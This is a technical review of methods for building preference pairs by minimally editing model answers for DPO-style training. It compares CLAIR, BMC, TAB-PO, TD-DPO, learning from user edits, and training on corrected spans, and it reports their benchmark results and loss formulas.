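An editor can make a preference pair by changing the part of a complete answer that makes it good or bad, then pairing the edited copy with the original. Pairs that begin at the diverging step share only the text before it, which DPO ignores. Edited pairs usually also share the text after the edit, and training on this shared suffix can make the preferred answer less likely. Several groups still build such pairs because they expect a model to learn more from them than from two answers written independently.

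### The argument and the objection

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue for edited pairs in roughly these steps:

1. Two answers written independently differ in many ways, and some of these have nothing to do with why one is better.
2. The preference label applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which differences matter.
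3. An answer and a minimal revision of it have fewer irrelevant differences.
4. Training on the revision therefore gives a clearer signal about the reason for the preference.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Huang and Goyal's model learned an irrelevant difference when it picked up emojis and bold text from its training pairs. The third step depends on the editor, since a language model told to fix a number may also polish the style.

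The objection is to the last step, which assumes that shared text has no effect. Independently written answers rarely share a long ending, so editing gives most pairs a shared suffix they would not otherwise have.

Both sides can be right about the same pair. In the earlier two-word example, a long suffix made the margin grow faster while the preferred answer lost probability. To find out which effect matters more, an experiment has to vary the overlap without changing who wrote the preferred answer. That is difficult because the editor is usually a much stronger model than the one being trained, and its edits also pass on some of its knowledge.

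### Improving a weak answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their method CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo makes the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the preferred answer. For comparison, they built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts.

| Source of the pair | Tokens in common | Edit distance in characters |
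|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: Llama's answer and its revision | 43% | 1,108 |
| Two answers from Llama, ranked by a judge model | 39% | 1,258 |
| Llama's answer and a new one from the stronger model | 24% | 1,607 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge model | 18% | 1,203 |

CLAIR gave the best results of the four datasets on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that ranks models much as people do. The best run raised Llama's score by 7.65 points and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The most useful control is the dataset in which the stronger model wrote the preferred answers from scratch instead of revising existing ones. Since both datasets used that model, access to it can't by itself explain CLAIR's lead.

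Overlap may not explain CLAIR's advantage either. Its pairs share only slightly more tokens than two ordinary samples from Llama, and their edit distance of 1,108 characters is about the length of a long paragraph. In the paper's example, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The comparison supports revising an answer over writing a new one, but it provides little evidence about pairs that differ in one word.

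The best run also used a different loss, APO (anchored preference optimization). With $r=\beta\Delta(y)$ for each answer, one version of it is

$$-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l).$$

Each answer has its own term in the loss, so training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one separately. The weight on an answer is $\sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$, which shrinks as $r$ moves away from zero. If $r$ is 1 for the preferred answer and −3 for the dispreferred one, the weights are 0.20 and 0.05, so the net effect on a shared prefix is to raise its probability. Another version deliberately lowers the probability of both answers, for models that already write better than their training data.

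*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing pairs instead. GPT-4 improves the dispreferred answer, using the preferred one as a guide, and the improved version replaces the preferred answer. The method, BMC, also gives more weight to the tokens that differ. Each is weighted by $1+\min(1/p,\,3)$, where $p$ is its current probability, and shared tokens have a weight of 1. In the two-word example, the deciding words have a probability of 0.5 and so a weight of 3. Cancelling the gain then takes 75 suffix tokens, compared with 25 under DPO.

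Jiang and colleagues tested the edited pairs and the weights separately. The first two columns show average accuracy for Llama 2 7B, and the last two show win rates for Llama 3 8B. The AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for length.

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| DPO, original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
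| DPO, pairs with a shared opening | 60.9 | 47.8 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Token weights, original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 17.9 |
| DPO, edited pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| BMC | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 18.1 |

In the pairs with a shared opening, the dispreferred answer began with the start of the preferred answer, and the fine-tuned model wrote the rest. Training on these pairs gave slightly worse results than training on the original pairs, so shared text is not enough to make a pair useful.

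Edited pairs improved three of the four scores under plain DPO, but the AlpacaEval gain depends on the length correction. The model's answers became 26% shorter, and its uncorrected win rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4%. No control had GPT-4 write the preferred answers from scratch, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4's knowledge. Using Llama 3 70B as the editor worked almost as well, but it is also much stronger than the models being trained.

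Another of their experiments tested overlap more directly by sorting 60,000 original UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance into six equal groups and training a separate model on each. With DPO, the closest pairs gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 7.7%, barely above the 7.5% before preference training. The third-closest group did best, at 10.5%, and the most distant pairs gave 7.9%. After GPT-4 edited the pairs, the closest group reached 10.8%, and the fourth-closest rose from 10.0% to 14.3%.

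Training on pairs that happened to have similar text did not help the model much, perhaps because two independent answers that look alike are often about equally good. Editing the same pairs did help, although it reduced their edit distance by only about a fifth. This suggests that the benefit comes more from what the editor changes than from how much text the answers share.

### Inserting an error into a good answer

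An editor can also build a pair by damaging the better answer. Jiang and colleagues compared the two directions, using their weighted loss throughout.

| Edit | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Improve the weak answer, guided by the good one | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Improve the weak answer without a guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Damage the good answer, guided by the weak one | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
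| Damage the good answer without a guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

Training on pairs made by inserting errors improved question answering but not mathematics, and it improved AlpacaEval results only when GPT-4 had a real weak answer to guide it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating subtle mistakes because they learn to write well. GPT-4's improved answers had a similarity of 0.88 to the real good ones, but its damaged answers had a similarity of only 0.73 to the real weak ones, as measured with an embedding model.

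The comparison has a confound, however. Training makes GPT-4's text more likely when GPT-4 improves a weak answer, but favors the dataset's original text over GPT-4's when GPT-4 damages a good one. Improving weak answers could therefore work better just because the model learns from GPT-4's writing.

An inserted error is also of little use if the model would never make it. The model has nothing to unlearn, and lowering the probability of such unlikely text can cause the squeezing effect. One way to avoid this is to insert mistakes the model does make.

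### Records that differ in one label

Fodeh and colleagues edit one answer to make pairs of structured records, which may differ in a single label. In one of their datasets, SciERC, the model reads scientific texts, lists the technical terms, labels their types, states the relations between them and links mentions of the same thing. For "GraphParser improves parsing", the correct record labels GraphParser as a method and parsing as a task. A dispreferred record might label parsing as a method too and leave everything else unchanged.

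They generate these errors in four steps:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on validation texts and match its records to the correct ones by the text they refer to.
2. Count how often the model confuses each label with each other label.
3. Pick a record from a correct output, with a higher chance for labels that the model often gets wrong.
4. Replace its label with a wrong one, drawn in proportion to how often the model makes that mistake.

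Suppose an output contains one method, one task and one metric, and the model mislabeled these types 30, 15 and 5 times in validation. The procedure then picks the task to mislabel 30% of the time. If 12 of the 15 mislabeled tasks were labeled as methods, it relabels the chosen task as a method 80% of the time. A small smoothing constant leaves some chance for mistakes that never occurred in validation. Other generated errors delete a record, add a false one or change a link. Generated errors make up 60% of the pairs, and the rest come from ambiguities that expert annotators had noticed.

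In SciERC outputs, only 13.4% of tokens determine the score, and the rest are mostly brackets, punctuation and field names. Fodeh and colleagues worry that training on the margin can make an important token less likely, which they call preferred-token erosion.

This is likelihood displacement at the level of one token. Their algebra shows only that it can happen. For a pair that differs in one label, Yuan and colleagues' theorem predicts that the label becomes more likely and that the tokens after it may become less likely.

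### The confidence-gated barrier

The method, TAB-PO (token-adaptive barrier preference optimization), adds a term to the DPO loss to protect these tokens. At each update, it selects the tokens in the preferred answer whose current probability is below a threshold $\tau$. It then adds $\lambda$ times their average negative log-probability:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}+\frac{\lambda}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}-\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t}).$$

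Here $G$ is the set of selected tokens. The main settings were $\tau=0.87$ and $\lambda=0.5$. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.95, the barrier selects the first two and adds $0.5\times(1.20+0.22)/2\approx0.36$ to the loss. It ignores the third, as it would a bracket that the model already predicts well. The barrier also applies to uncertain tokens in the shared prefix.

The preference term weakens as the margin grows, but the barrier does not. With $\beta=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, DPO multiplies each token's gradient by 0.25 at a margin of 0 and by 0.003 at a margin of 10. With two selected tokens, the barrier multiplies each one's gradient by 0.25 until that token reaches the threshold. Late in training, TAB-PO is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the selected tokens that are still below the threshold.

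The next table shows SciERC results as F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's predictions that are correct with the share of correct items it finds.

| Model | Task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | relations | 22.5 | 25.2 | 27.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | linked mentions | 9.7 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | relations | 50.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 56.6 |
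| Llama 3.1 8B | linked mentions | 40.2 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | relations | 53.3 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | linked mentions | 49.6 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 60.8 |

On SciERC, TAB-PO raised the relation score by an average of 7.9 points and the linking score by 10.1 across all six models in the study, while DPO raised them by only 0.6 and 1.5. On the other dataset, which consists of messages between patients and clinicians, DPO sometimes made results worse. For example, it lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's score for the main labels by 5.1 points.

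The 70B model also beat the best proprietary model by 8.4 points on relations, but supervised fine-tuning alone had already put it 3.0 points ahead.

The results don't show how much the dispreferred records contributed, because no run used the barrier alone. Replacing the confusion-based errors with ones from experts lowered SciERC scores by 1.3 points on average, so the choice of errors mattered somewhat. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.1 removed about 1.1 points of Llama 3.2 3B's total gain of 4.7.

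With the threshold at 0.25, the same model's linking score fell to 23.7, well below the 31.0 it reached with DPO and no barrier. This is hard to explain, because a barrier that covers fewer tokens should give a result between DPO and the full method. Strong pushes on a few very unlikely tokens may have destabilized training, or the DPO runs may have used different settings.

### Edits in both directions

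*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Step-DPO) trains models for Chinese therapy dialogues with autistic children, where a reply should not praise a wrong answer or go along with a change of subject. GPT-4.1 corrects model replies that make such a mistake and inserts one into replies that are already acceptable. After an expert removed bad pairs, 912 remained for training and 182 for testing.

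To test the argument for minimal edits, they also built a second dataset the same way but without telling GPT-4.1 to keep its changes small. The small edits gave better results with all five losses they tried. The share of acceptable replies from Qwen2.5 7B rose from 84.1% to 86.8% with DPO, a gain of five test replies, and from 87.9% to 92.3% with the paper's own loss, a gain of eight. Even with small edits, the training pairs were not near-copies, since the two replies in a pair had an average similarity of only 37%.

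The same study supports the objection to edited pairs. DPO made replies longer and more repetitive, but these problems almost disappeared when the researchers removed all shared tokens from the loss.

| Training | Acceptable replies | Average length in tokens | Repeated four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.2% | 9.5 | 1.0% |
| DPO | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.1% |
| DPO without the shared tokens | 87.9% | 9.3 | 0.5% |
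| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.3% |

In this experiment, the shared tokens contributed almost nothing to what the model was meant to learn and caused most of the damage. The token that ends a reply is a likely cause. If the loss includes this token, it is part of the shared suffix in every pair, and by Yuan and colleagues' theorem it can become less likely. Lai and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of stopping at the end of the reference replies. A less likely end token would also explain why repetition was no lower with the larger edits (4.6%), since both replies end with the same token however much else they share.

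TD-DPO doubles the weight of differing tokens in the dispreferred reply and halves the weight of shared ones. All tokens in the preferred reply keep a weight of 1, so a shared prefix gets a net weight of +0.5. Using the same weights in both replies makes the shared prefix cancel out, but it gave 90.1% acceptable replies and more repetition. Changing the weights only in the preferred reply gave 80.8% acceptable replies.

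### Corrections made by users

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts. At no extra cost, each correction provides an example for supervised fine-tuning and a preference pair in which the corrected text is preferred over the draft. The developers of Llama 3.1 used human revisions, though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think the aim was to increase the difference in quality rather than to keep edits small.

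*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to learn from such corrections. Qwen3 32B simulated the users, editing drafts from Llama 3.1 8B to suit a hidden list of preferences, such as a brief style or bullet points. A "strong" user applied the whole list each time and a "weak" user only part of it. After training, the researchers measured how much a strong user still had to edit, as the edit distance divided by the draft's length.

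| Training | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries with a strong user, DPO was worse than no training, but DPO with a likelihood term was by far the best. The DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed such output before measuring it. This pattern would fit a fall in the probability of good text, although the researchers did not measure that probability. For emails, DPO worked well without the likelihood term.

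Misra and colleagues also analyze why supervised fine-tuning did so badly with the weak user's summaries. If users fix only some of the faults in a draft, a model trained to imitate their edits learns to leave the other faults in. They assume that an edit reaches the ideal text with a probability of at least $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, up to 75% of the distance to the ideal model may remain, however many edits the model is trained on. DPO can avoid this limit because it only needs the edits to improve the draft. This result requires data that cover the relevant answers well. It also applies only to the best solution of the loss, so the preferred answer's probability could still fall during training.

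Real users also leave many drafts unchanged, which is a sign of approval. Both texts in the resulting pair are identical, so the pair provides no training signal for DPO, but supervised fine-tuning can still use the draft.

### Training only on the correction

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, use no dispreferred answer. They train Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as writing only in capitals or in a given language. An editor, either a script or GPT-5, finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. The model continues from there until the next violation, which the editor corrects in the same way. The corrected spans average fewer than two tokens.

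Training applies an ordinary likelihood loss only to these spans, and a penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions on the text it wrote itself. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows whether the model kept its skill at olympiad mathematics.

| Training | Obeys instructions | Obeys new kinds of instructions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
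| Supervised fine-tuning on the whole corrected text | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-5's solutions | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrected spans, fixed dataset | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Corrected spans, new ones during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Training on the whole corrected text scored 40%, while training on the fixed set of spans from the same texts scored 87%. The penalty explains little of this gap, since training on the spans without it still scored 85%. It mattered more for new kinds of instructions, where the score without it was only 30%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore suffer from gradient dilution too, and much of the benefit of edits may come from knowing which tokens to train on.

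Yakovleva and colleagues also write out a DPO version, in which the corrected span is preferred over the model's original text, but they leave the comparison for future work. For one-token corrections, the two losses may differ less than expected. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, the wrong token it wrote 0.7, and all others combined 0.1. In the simplified model with a frozen hidden state, a likelihood step changes these scores by +0.8, −0.7 and −0.1, while a DPO step changes them by +1, −1 and 0. The likelihood loss already lowers the score of the likeliest wrong token the most, so marking that token as dispreferred adds little. If the wrong token had a probability of only 0.1 and the others combined 0.7, the likelihood step would lower its score by just 0.1, and a DPO step would lower it much more.

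So a contrast isn't always necessary, but it helped in other experiments. In the therapy dialogues, Qwen2.5 7B gave 68.1% acceptable replies after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, compared with 86.8% after DPO on the same pairs. Two other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. However, the fine-tuning used whole replies, as did the weak baseline in Yakovleva and colleagues' study. None of these studies compares DPO with a likelihood loss on only the edited tokens, using the same edits. Partial corrections, like those of the weak user, would be the hardest test for the likelihood loss, because the corrected text is better than the draft but not good enough to imitate.
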